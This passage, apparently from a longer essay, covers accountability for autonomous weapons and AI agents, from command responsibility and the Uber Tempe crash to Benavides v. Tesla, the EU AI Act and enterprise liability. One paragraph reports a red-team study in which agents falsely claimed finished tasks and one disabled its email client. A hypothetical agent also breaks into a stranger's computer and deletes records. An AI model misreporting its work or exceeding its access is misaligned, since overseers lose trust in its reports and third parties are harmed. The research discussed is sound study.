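### The accountability argument, premise by premise

The argument in *Mind the Gap* resembles Sparrow's but relies on criminal law:

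1. When a soldier deliberately kills civilians, someone must face punishment. The laws of war oblige states to prosecute war crimes, and human rights law gives victims a right to a remedy.
2. Punishing an individual deters others and shows victims that their rights mattered. Compensation does too little of either.
3. An autonomous weapon could do what a war criminal does, but a court could not punish it. Besides Sparrow's objection that a machine cannot suffer, the weapon has no intentions, and international criminal courts generally try only human beings.
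4. A court can convict a commander or operator who intended the crime, or a superior who had power over the criminal and culpably failed to use it.
5. The people around an autonomous weapon will usually fall into neither group, because it selects targets itself and may do so in ways they did not foresee.
6. Some killings that would be war crimes if a soldier committed them will therefore leave nobody to punish.

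Human Rights Watch concludes that states should ban weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The second premise of its argument matters most for the choice between control and benefit. It rules out no-fault compensation as a substitute for punishment, but gives no reason to deny victims compensation. Human Rights Watch accepts that it would be relatively easy to hold the state that used the weapon responsible, and focuses on the responsibility of individuals.

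The sixth step alone does not imply a ban, because states could instead allow the weapons only in places without civilians, as some supporters propose. Human Rights Watch replies that such limits fail under pressure. Supporters of cluster munitions argued that an army could lawfully drop them on a military target in an empty desert, yet even generally responsible armed forces used them widely in populated areas. This is a good reason to distrust narrow exceptions, but whether it justifies a complete ban also depends on how many civilians the alternatives would kill.

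### Command responsibility

The fifth premise depends largely on a doctrine called command responsibility, which makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime. Suppose a captain reads a report that one of her platoons has been shooting prisoners. She does nothing, and the platoon shoots five more. To convict her, prosecutors would need to prove that:

- the soldiers committed a crime;
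- she knew about it or had reason to know;
- she failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish it; and
- she had effective control over the soldiers.

These elements are all straightforward for the captain, but Human Rights Watch argues that each becomes a problem if an autonomous weapon replaces the platoon.

A weapon has no intentions, so it cannot commit a crime, and under this doctrine a commander is liable only for crimes that subordinates commit. This is the strongest objection because no improvement in engineering would remove it. In making the other objections, Human Rights Watch assumes that a court has somehow overcome this one.

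It is hard to prove that a commander knew of a particular attack beforehand, because the commander would know only if the weapon reported its targets first. If the commander could then review and veto them, the weapon would no longer be fully autonomous. Prosecutors could try to show that the commander had reason to know, but this requires that the commander had information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Carelessly failing to look for such information is not enough. Human Rights Watch leaves open whether an unlawful attack by one robot would put a commander on notice about every robot of the same model. It often should, because two copies of the same software probably share their faults, whereas two soldiers in a platoon may behave very differently. Knowledge might therefore be easier to prove after the first incident than it is with human troops.

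Nobody can meaningfully punish a weapon, so the commander's duty is limited to prevention. Human Rights Watch observes that the weapon may act too fast for anyone to interrupt it, or may have lost its radio link. These difficulties arise once the weapon is in the air, but a commander who has already received a warning can refuse to launch it.

Effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish, whatever the commander's rank. Human Rights Watch argues that a commander would bear no command responsibility for anything an autonomous weapon did during a period without such control. This rule creates a bad incentive if a commander can escape liability by choosing a weapon that nobody can recall.

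A prosecutor could avoid the doctrine by treating the weapon as an ordinary weapon and the commander as the attacker. Human Rights Watch thinks this would work only if the commander deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime, such as killing civilians.

### Bo's reply that the gap is not inevitable

Heller accepts that some killings by autonomous weapons would leave nobody to punish, but denies that this is unique to them. A soldier who fires at a vehicle, honestly believing it is an enemy tank, commits no war crime if it turns out to be a bus. Heller therefore thinks the accountability gap matters only if it is larger with autonomous weapons than with human soldiers, and he expects the weapons to make fewer mistakes.

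Marta Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, replied to Heller in the online edition of the *Harvard National Security Journal*. She agrees that a gap already exists and says it extends beyond the cases Heller discusses, but she argues that no one should treat it as inevitable. Some of it results from choices. For example, laws are written mainly for intended harm, and governments have little will to investigate other harm.

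Bo also disputes the comparison between human and machine error. States have not agreed on what error rate would make an autonomous weapon unlawful, and statistics on mistakes by human soldiers are lacking. In practice, human and machine errors mix. A programmer defines what a target looks like, other workers label the training data, software proposes a target, and an officer approves it. If civilians die, the cause may be a series of linked mistakes, none of which would have been enough alone.

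Bo expects criminal law to adapt, with prosecutors more often charging people with failing to supervise or stop a system. Courts would ask whether the accused knew of the risk to civilians rather than whether they intended to hit them. Programmers, and the officials who check whether new weapons are lawful, might also face charges. Bo acknowledges that courts may be unable to establish what caused a strike if nobody can explain how the software reached its decision. She also warns against simply blaming the nearest operator.

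Bo's reply concerns what the law could become, so it does not show that Human Rights Watch misread the law in 2015. When she wrote, no court had tried a war crimes case involving an autonomous weapon. Her proposals would keep control as the basis of accountability, but would widen the range of people whose control counts and include control exercised before the strike.

### Thirty minutes over a farming district

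An invented case shows how the wordings and the criminal law apply together. An artillery commander believes enemy radar trucks are hidden in a farming district and releases a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The munition will search an area of four kilometres by five for thirty minutes and attack anything that matches the shape of a radar truck. A surveillance drone has just checked the area and found no civilians. Jamming soon cuts the radio link. In the 22nd minute, the munition hits a lorry carrying irrigation equipment and kills three farm workers.

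The commander controlled the type of target, the area and the duration, but nobody decided to attack that lorry. The munition falls within the CCW experts' description because the commander picked neither the specific target nor the moment.

Limits on time and area matter more here than they seem to. At 40 kilometres an hour, a lorry 20 kilometres outside the search area at launch could have driven into it by the end of the half-hour search. To rule out civilian traffic for the whole flight, the commander would have needed to know about every vehicle within that distance. A six-minute search would have reduced it to four kilometres. A short search keeps the commander's information current, which is necessary both for obeying the law and for holding the commander responsible afterwards.

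On Article 36's account, whether the commander had meaningful human control depends on whether the individual attack was the release or the dive on the lorry. A person started the release with some knowledge of the area, but nobody started the dive. The American formula is easier to meet, since the commander decided how, when, where and why to use the munition. The ICRC's approach permits a radar truck as a target, but the launch would be suspect because civilians were likely to drive through. The September text is the hardest to apply. It requires "appropriate" limits without specifying whether thirty minutes is appropriate near a farm road, and it requires a way to stop the weapon only where feasible, when jamming may have made stopping it impossible.

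Command responsibility fails because the munition committed no crime, and direct responsibility fails because the commander did not mean to attack civilians. If the unit had received a report two weeks earlier that this model confuses farm lorries with radar trucks, the commander would have had reason to know of the danger and could have prevented the deaths by not launching the munition. Command responsibility would still fail, because no subordinate committed a crime, but a court could convict under the risk-based approach that Bo expects. The tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also trace the deaths to the launch. Neither approach determines whether the commander's state owes the workers' families money, which is a matter for the law on state liability.

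### The November 2026 review conference

On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*), and China abstained. The CCW, unlike the General Assembly, cannot act without consensus.

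The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with rival plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol that year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, had proposed a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of meetings a year. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. It argued that states could update such a document more easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

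Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates met informally. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France suggested a mix of binding and non-binding parts. The conference's final document does not name the states that objected, so the evidence about who blocked what comes from diplomats and observers.

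Løvold (2026) describes the last night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter article from Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both expressions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday 21 November, the morning after the conference was due to end.

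Under the decision, the expert group will write an instrument by consensus and "without prejudging its nature". It will set out how the laws of war apply to these weapons and how states should implement them. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the CCW's members in 2028. Its report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. So no treaty is due in 2028, and any member can block the recommendation.

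The decision still goes further than the group's previous task of collecting elements for a possible instrument. The conference endorsed those elements, and the group now has to write the instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that it could also be viewed pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The campaigners have the better case on binding rules, since the mandate leaves Russia and the United States with the veto they already had.

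Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent's version would cover more than the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it would be easy to satisfy, because involvement is a weaker requirement than control. For example, the commander who released the munition over the farming district was involved in the decision that killed the three workers.

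## People who are nominally in control but cannot prevent the harm

Under the control test, a person can be accountable simply because they sit at the wheel or have a stop button. Whether that is fair depends on what they could have done with that control. An operator who gets a warning a fifth of a second before a crash is nominally in control but has almost no chance of preventing it.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputation of the technology. Elish thinks this can happen by accident or by design.

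One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that measured the water level directly, so the operators judged it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but concluded that without "human failures" the accident would have been minor.

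Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that they took a disproportionate share of the blame. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running, and designers had built a control room that misled the operators. A person is therefore a moral crumple zone only if they had little control and took more blame than that control warranted.

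### The Uber crash in Tempe

Elish opens with a more recent crash, which fits her concept less well. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was its only occupant.

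The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down |
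| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but predicts that she will stay out of the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second |
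| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends; an alert sounds as the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The software tracked Herzberg until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating a person who was steadily crossing the road as a new object. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its drivers to watch for them.

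The Volvo had a factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Uber's own system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. If braking at that limit could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. The one-second suppression of braking was meant to prevent violent braking for false alarms, but the driver got no alert when it began.

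Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results probably overstate somewhat how well the braking would have worked.

Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

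The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg, who was in plain view under the streetlights, and start to respond. That would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Because Vasquez had real control and did not use it, this is not a clear case of a moral crumple zone, as it would be if nobody could have stopped the car in time.

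Uber had more control than Vasquez, its safety driver, and had held it for longer. In late 2017 it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, partly to put more cars on the road. It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so it knew that drivers' attention wandered. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. Research on complacency shows that people become worse at catching failures as the failures become rarer, so a company that improves its software makes the remaining errors harder for its safety drivers to catch.

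The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of drivers and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. By law the NTSB does not assign fault or liability, and nobody can use its report as evidence in a civil claim for damages.

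Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but in September 2020 they charged Vasquez, the safety driver, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that a crash was bound to happen after Uber removed the second employee from its test cars. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to watch the road. Both were right, so it is hard to defend a result in which only Vasquez was prosecuted.

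Uber's employee, Vasquez, was blamed and punished for the crash, but the company paid the civil claim. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, reports that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Because of the settlement, no court decided what Uber owed or on what basis. Vicarious liability might have made the company pay even if the crash had been entirely Vasquez's fault.

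The control test did not require this outcome, because it also covers the managers who removed the second operator and the engineers who suppressed the braking. But investigators, prosecutors and reporters may apply the test to whoever was nearest when the harm happened, because that person's lapse is the easiest to see and prove.

### Dividing the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can find more than one party at fault for the same harm. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

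In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing the total against Tesla to about $243 million.

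McGee had far more control than Vasquez's employer had left her with. He owned the car, chose when to use Autopilot and, according to Tesla's supporters, was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The jury still put a third of the fault on the manufacturer. The plaintiffs had argued that the car was defective because it lacked three things:

- a geographical limit that would have stopped Autopilot working on that road;
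- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention; and
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

All three concern control that Tesla exercised years earlier, when it designed the car. The first two would also have made it harder for a driver to stop watching. A verdict of this kind rests on the fact that a manufacturer can influence how attentive its customers are. Britain went further with a 2024 law that gives users of approved self-driving cars immunity from prosecution for how the car drives.

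*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade associations, asks the appeals court to overturn the verdict. It argues that the missing features were not standard in 2019, that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and that nobody needs a warning that distracted driving can kill. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car stop for threats that don't exist, which is similar to Uber's reason for suppressing braking in Tempe. It also predicts that manufacturers will drop new safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for leaving out others.

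The argument about braking has some merit, because a design that prevents one crash may cause another. The argument that McGee's behaviour was too reckless to count against Tesla is weaker. In 2017 the NTSB attributed a fatal crash of another Tesla on Autopilot, in Williston, Florida, partly to the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation, so by 2019 the company had good reason to expect that some drivers would stop watching the road.

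Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have sided with Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court upholds liability, they want it to cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

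### What the EU's AI Act requires of human oversight

A jury considers control after someone is hurt, while the EU's AI Act tries to ensure beforehand that the person overseeing a system can intervene effectively. The Act's human oversight rules apply to high-risk systems, a category that covers listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts.

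Article 14 is mainly about design. Developers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

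Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people the necessary support. The article's other duties apply to the organisation as a whole.

The Act as passed in 2024 would have applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to those dates in May 2026, so most deployers are probably not yet bound by these duties.

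The two articles address much of what went wrong in Tempe. A company that had to guard against automation bias would have found it harder to justify removing the second operator. But neither article limits how many systems one person may watch. A deployer could argue that a trained employee with a stop button and forty screens satisfies the wording, and a regulator would have to answer that this person lacks the "necessary support".

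### How well people supervise AI

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, doubts that rules of this kind work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and rarely make the combined decision more accurate. He also argues that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms seem safe. An agency can adopt a poor tool and cite its human overseer as a safeguard, and when the tool fails, the blame shifts to that person. Green's criticism is that legislators can write into law in advance the arrangement Elish describes, in which individuals absorb the blame for an accident.

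Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approved the plan. The AI Act requires less. People must be able to oversee a system effectively, but the Act does not expressly require deployers to measure how many errors their supervisors catch.

More recent studies mostly support Green's first criticism. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half the doctors could consult chatbot advice without errors, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The doctors with error-free advice scored about 85% on diagnosis, and those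 with flawed advice scored about 73%. The trial was small and used written cases instead of patients, but the flawed advice lowered scores even though the doctors were trained and had reason to be sceptical.

Working with AI may also weaken the skills people need to supervise it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the tool, the share of patients found to have at least one such growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes, such as in the patients or workload, may explain part of the fall.

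Neither study put one person in charge of many agents. There is more evidence about organisations' concerns with that arrangement than about how well their supervisors perform in it. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten specialists and surveyed 370 executives for Credo AI, a company that sells software for governing AI. The specialists said that deployers find it hard to keep a human watching every agent and its decisions. In the survey, 80% of the executives rated automatic safeguards that block agents from breaking policy as critical or highly critical. Credo AI has a commercial interest in that answer, but it is consistent with the laboratory findings, because if people are poor at catching errors, it makes sense to prevent some of them by other means.

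A supervisor who relies on an agent's own reports of its work may also receive false information. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents fail. The agents had email accounts, file storage and the power to run commands. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent, which had no tool for deleting an email, disabled its email client to protect a secret, without reliably checking that the secret was gone. The researchers were looking for failures and many were deliberately hostile, so the study shows that false reports happen but not how often.

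### What real control takes

Uber's changes after the crash are the best evidence that human control is still possible. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time, left Volvo's braking switched on and limited the cars to 25 miles an hour. It also stopped suppressing emergency braking. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The company had given the new drivers more time, help and backup than Vasquez had, though they were no better by nature.

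Whether a supervisor can prevent harm depends on having enough time to act, accurate information, the authority to intervene, the skill to know when to intervene, and a workload light enough to pay attention. The night supervisor in the ordering example, who watches forty agents alone, is in a worse position to prevent harm than even Vasquez was.

| What control takes | Safety driver in Tempe | Night supervisor |
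|---|---|---|
| Time | Two to four seconds, if watching | Perhaps none, if the agent deletes the records before an alert appears |
| Information | A clear view of the road, but no alert when the software suppressed braking | Whatever the screen shows, which may be only the agent's own report |
| Authority | Could take over the car at any moment | Can stop an agent, but cannot change which accounts it can reach |
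| Skill | Three weeks of training and 73 runs on that route | Must recognise from a log that a computer belongs to a stranger |
| Workload | One car, without the second operator | Forty agents |

Some invented but modest figures show how much the workload matters. If each of 40 agents takes one action a minute, together they take 19,200 actions in an eight-hour shift. A supervisor who needs 30 seconds to check an action properly can check only 960 of them, or 5%, even without taking a break. A harmful action picked at random would escape notice 19 times out of 20. Alerts would help only if the software that raises them can tell a break-in from an ordinary failed order.

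The NTSB's question about Vasquez, what an attentive person in the same seat would have done, is also the right one to ask about the night supervisor. An attentive driver in Tempe would probably have stopped or slowed the car, but an attentive supervisor would probably have been looking at one of the other 39 agents. If this supervisor had been watching television, the firm would have reason to discipline them, but it would be hard to show that their inattention caused the $10 million loss. Blaming them for it would make them a moral crumple zone in Elish's full sense.

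The supervisor would bear some of the blame if they had ignored a clear warning. Suppose the screen had shown for five minutes that an agent was trying passwords on an unknown company's computer, and the supervisor saw this and did nothing. They would have had the time, information and authority to act. The firm would still have to explain why one person was watching forty agents.

The firm could also give the supervisor real control with little effort, by programming its systems to hold any request to delete files or connect to an unfamiliar computer until a person approves it. If ten such requests came up in a night, the supervisor could spend ten minutes on each and still have most of the shift free. The block would have to sit outside the agent, in the firm's network or account settings, so that the agent could not bypass it. If the systems also held hundreds of harmless actions a night,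 the supervisor would soon stop reading them and would again lack real control. But a supervisor who had only ten requests to consider, and who approved the fatal one without reading it, could fairly be held accountable.

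## Enterprise liability and the argument that those who profit should pay

If a night supervisor approves a request without reading it and a business loses its records, the supervisor may deserve to lose their job, but their wages will never cover a $10 million loss. Unless someone else pays, the business bears that loss. Enterprise liability is the most developed argument for making the organisation that profits from running the agents pay, even if nobody there was careless. In *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*, Keating (2001) argues that an activity should bear the cost of the accidents characteristic of it, and that the people who profit from the activity should share that cost so that it does not fall on whoever is hurt.

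Enterprise liability is one reason for having a rule of strict liability, but the rule is older. In the 1860s English judges made a mill owner pay when his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. Rabin (1996), in *Some Thoughts on the Ideology of Enterprise Liability*, finds that judges in such cases were thinking about what neighbours owe each other. He finds no sign that judges in the American blasting cases from around 1900 considered who could best spread the loss or prevent the next one.

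Product liability applies to things that an organisation sells, and it usually depends on a defect. Keating classes the rule for manufacturing faults, such as the one in the kettle, as enterprise liability. Claims about bad designs or missing warnings often depend on whether the maker acted reasonably, which is close to negligence. In the ordering example, product liability would apply to the developer rather than the logistics firm, which uses agents but does not sell them.

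Enterprise liability also helps to explain why employers are vicariously liable for their employees' wrongs, but its rationale extends to accidents in which nobody did wrong. So even if the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is right that nobody can be vicariously liable for a software agent, the rationale for making the firm pay still applies.

### From factory injuries to a drunken sailor

Enterprise liability began with the workers' compensation laws that Britain and many American states passed around 1900. Before then, a worker who lost a hand in a machine generally had to prove that the employer was at fault. The new laws gave injured workers compensation regardless of fault, usually in smaller, fixed amounts. They didn't cover members of the public, so if a boiler exploded, the factory had to compensate an injured worker, but an injured passer-by still had to prove carelessness.

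Keating traces the idea into the common law, the law judges make by deciding cases, through three American scholars. Jeremiah Smith predicted in 1914 that courts could not keep fault as their general principle while legislatures rejected it for workplaces. In 1923 Young B. Smith used the reasoning behind workers' compensation to justify vicarious liability, which had looked like an outdated exception to the fault principle. Guido Calabresi turned the idea into a general economic theory in 1961.

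The clearest American statement of the idea is in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), which Keating (1997) discusses at length in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*. In March 1963, a Coast Guard ship was under repair in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn. A seaman named Lane came back drunk from shore leave and, for no known reason, turned three wheels on the dock wall about twenty times each. The wheels controlled the flooding of tanks on one side of the dock. The ship slid off its blocks and fell against the wall, and parts of the dock sank.

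Under the usual test, an employer paid only if the employee had acted at least partly to serve the employer, and Lane plainly had not. Judge Henry Friendly, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, held the government liable anyway, because an enterprise cannot justly disclaim accidents characteristic of its activities. Anyone could foresee that sailors crossing the dock might damage it, and that was enough, even though nobody could have foreseen what Lane would do. Friendly did not think liability would prevent accidents. Most modern dry docks had locks on their valves, and making the Coast Guard pay might even weaken the dock owner's reason to fit them. He also did not think the government's ability to pay was enough to justify liability.

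The Supreme Court of Canada reasoned similarly in *Bazley v. Curry* (1999). A charity that ran homes for troubled children employed Curry, who sexually abused children in his care. The charity had checked on him before hiring him and did not know he was dangerous. The court held it liable without finding it careless, because its activity had materially increased the risk of this kind of abuse. Curry's job was to act as a parent, which included bathing the children and putting them to bed. The charity would not have been liable if the job had merely put him in the same building as a victim.

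Both courts considered what risks the activity had created, rather than whether the employer could have stopped the wrongdoer at the time. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer while clearing a failed order resembles Lane in that nobody told it to do so and nobody could have predicted the particular act. But both cases involved a wrong committed by a person, so they support a claim against the logistics firm only by analogy.

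### Keating's argument from fairness

Friendly appealed to a sense of justice without explaining it in much detail. Keating supplies an explanation, which has four steps:

1. Some activities regularly injure people even when those running them take reasonable care.
2. Under negligence law, the people who run such an activity keep its gains, including what they save on precautions, and a few unlucky victims bear the cost of the accidents that care did not prevent.
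3. Fairness requires people to share the burdens of an activity in proportion to what they gain from it.
4. An enterprise can spread the cost of its accidents among those who gain, through prices or insurance.

He concludes that an enterprise should pay for the accidents characteristic of its activity, whether or not it was careless.

One of Keating's examples is the waterworks in Iowa City. The city left its water mains in the ground until they broke, because digging them up for inspection was expensive. In 1964 the Iowa Supreme Court made it pay for the damage from a burst main. Keating accepts that the practice may have been reasonable, since bursts are fairly rare and do modest damage. He thinks it is unreasonable for the city to keep the savings and leave the owner of the flooded property to pay. Suppose the city serves 50,000 households and has ten bursts a year, each causing one owner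 $20,000 of damage. Compensating all ten owners would cost each household $4 a year.

AI agents fit the first step less neatly than water mains. Keating contrasts organised activities with isolated acts, such as an 1850 case in which a man trying to separate two fighting dogs hit a bystander with his stick. The man could not have budgeted for that accident. A firm with forty agents is more like the waterworks, but it might go for years without a serious accident and then have one that ruins it. The developer, whose model may run at thousands of firms, is much more likely to see accidents at a steady rate. The first step therefore holds best for the developer, although the benefit test points first to the firm.

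The second step is easiest to accept when the victim is a stranger. The business that lost its records gained nothing from the agents, while the firm saved the cost of a second supervisor and the wages of the people who would otherwise have ordered supplies overnight. If one supervisor for forty agents counts as reasonable care, the firm keeps both savings under negligence law.

Critics have mostly attacked the third step. The legal scholar George Fletcher thought fairness was about risk. He argued that drivers endanger each other about equally and each gets the freedom to drive as a fair return, so the law need only penalise careless drivers. Keating answers that risk seldom disrupts a life until it turns into harm, and he thinks the law should also share out the cost of that harm where it can.

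Economists object that courts should also consider what victims could have done. The business, for example, might have backed up its records for a few hundred dollars. Keating generally answers that people need not arrange their lives and property to save money for those who endanger them. He cites a Texas case in which a man bitten by his neighbour's vicious hog recovered damages, even though he was an expert shot and could have killed it beforehand. But Keating also accepts that a victim's carelessness can count when taking care would not have disrupted their normal life. Most businesses keep backups for other reasons, so by his reasoning a court could fairly reduce the $10 million if this business had none.

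Much of the argument depends on the fourth step, that the enterprise can spread the loss. Keating concedes that if it cannot, strict liability merely moves a disaster from an unlucky victim to an unlucky injurer. Insurance can help small firms, but he notes that it works best when losses are independent, unlike damage from an earthquake. Copies of the same AI model share flaws, so the losses they cause may not be independent. If a faulty update caused ten $10 million losses in one week, a year's premiums of $10,000 from each of a thousand firms would cover only one of them.

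Control matters more to this argument than the slogan "those who profit should pay" suggests. Keating finds that in the core cases the enterprise directly controlled the circumstances leading up to the accident. Iowa City set its own maintenance schedule, and the Coast Guard had authority over its sailors that the dock owner lacked. He also argues that control is what lets an enterprise collect the gains. Custers and colleagues similarly hold that benefit presupposes some influence. But this is control over how the activity runs, and an enterprise can have it without being able to stop a particular accident.

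### Priest's objection that the liability has no limit

In *The Invention of Enterprise Liability* (1985), the legal scholar George Priest argued that the theory, as American courts had applied it to products, had no natural stopping point and led to absolute liability. He traced the theory to three assumptions: that manufacturers have more power than consumers over the dangers of products, that they can insure more easily, and that they will make safer products if they bear all the costs of accidents. These assumptions apply to almost any accident involving a product. If someone cuts a finger with a well-made kitchen knife, the manufacturer could still insure against the injury more easily than the cook.

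Keating replies that Priest has described a different theory. If liability rests on fairness, an enterprise pays only for its characteristic risks, meaning risks "different from those attendant on the activities of the community in general". The phrase is Friendly's, and he wrote that the government would not have been liable if Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking. Keating also cites a case in which noise from blasting frightened mother mink into killing their young. The court refused compensation because it attributed the loss to the unusual sensitivity of mink rather than to the risks that make blasting dangerous.

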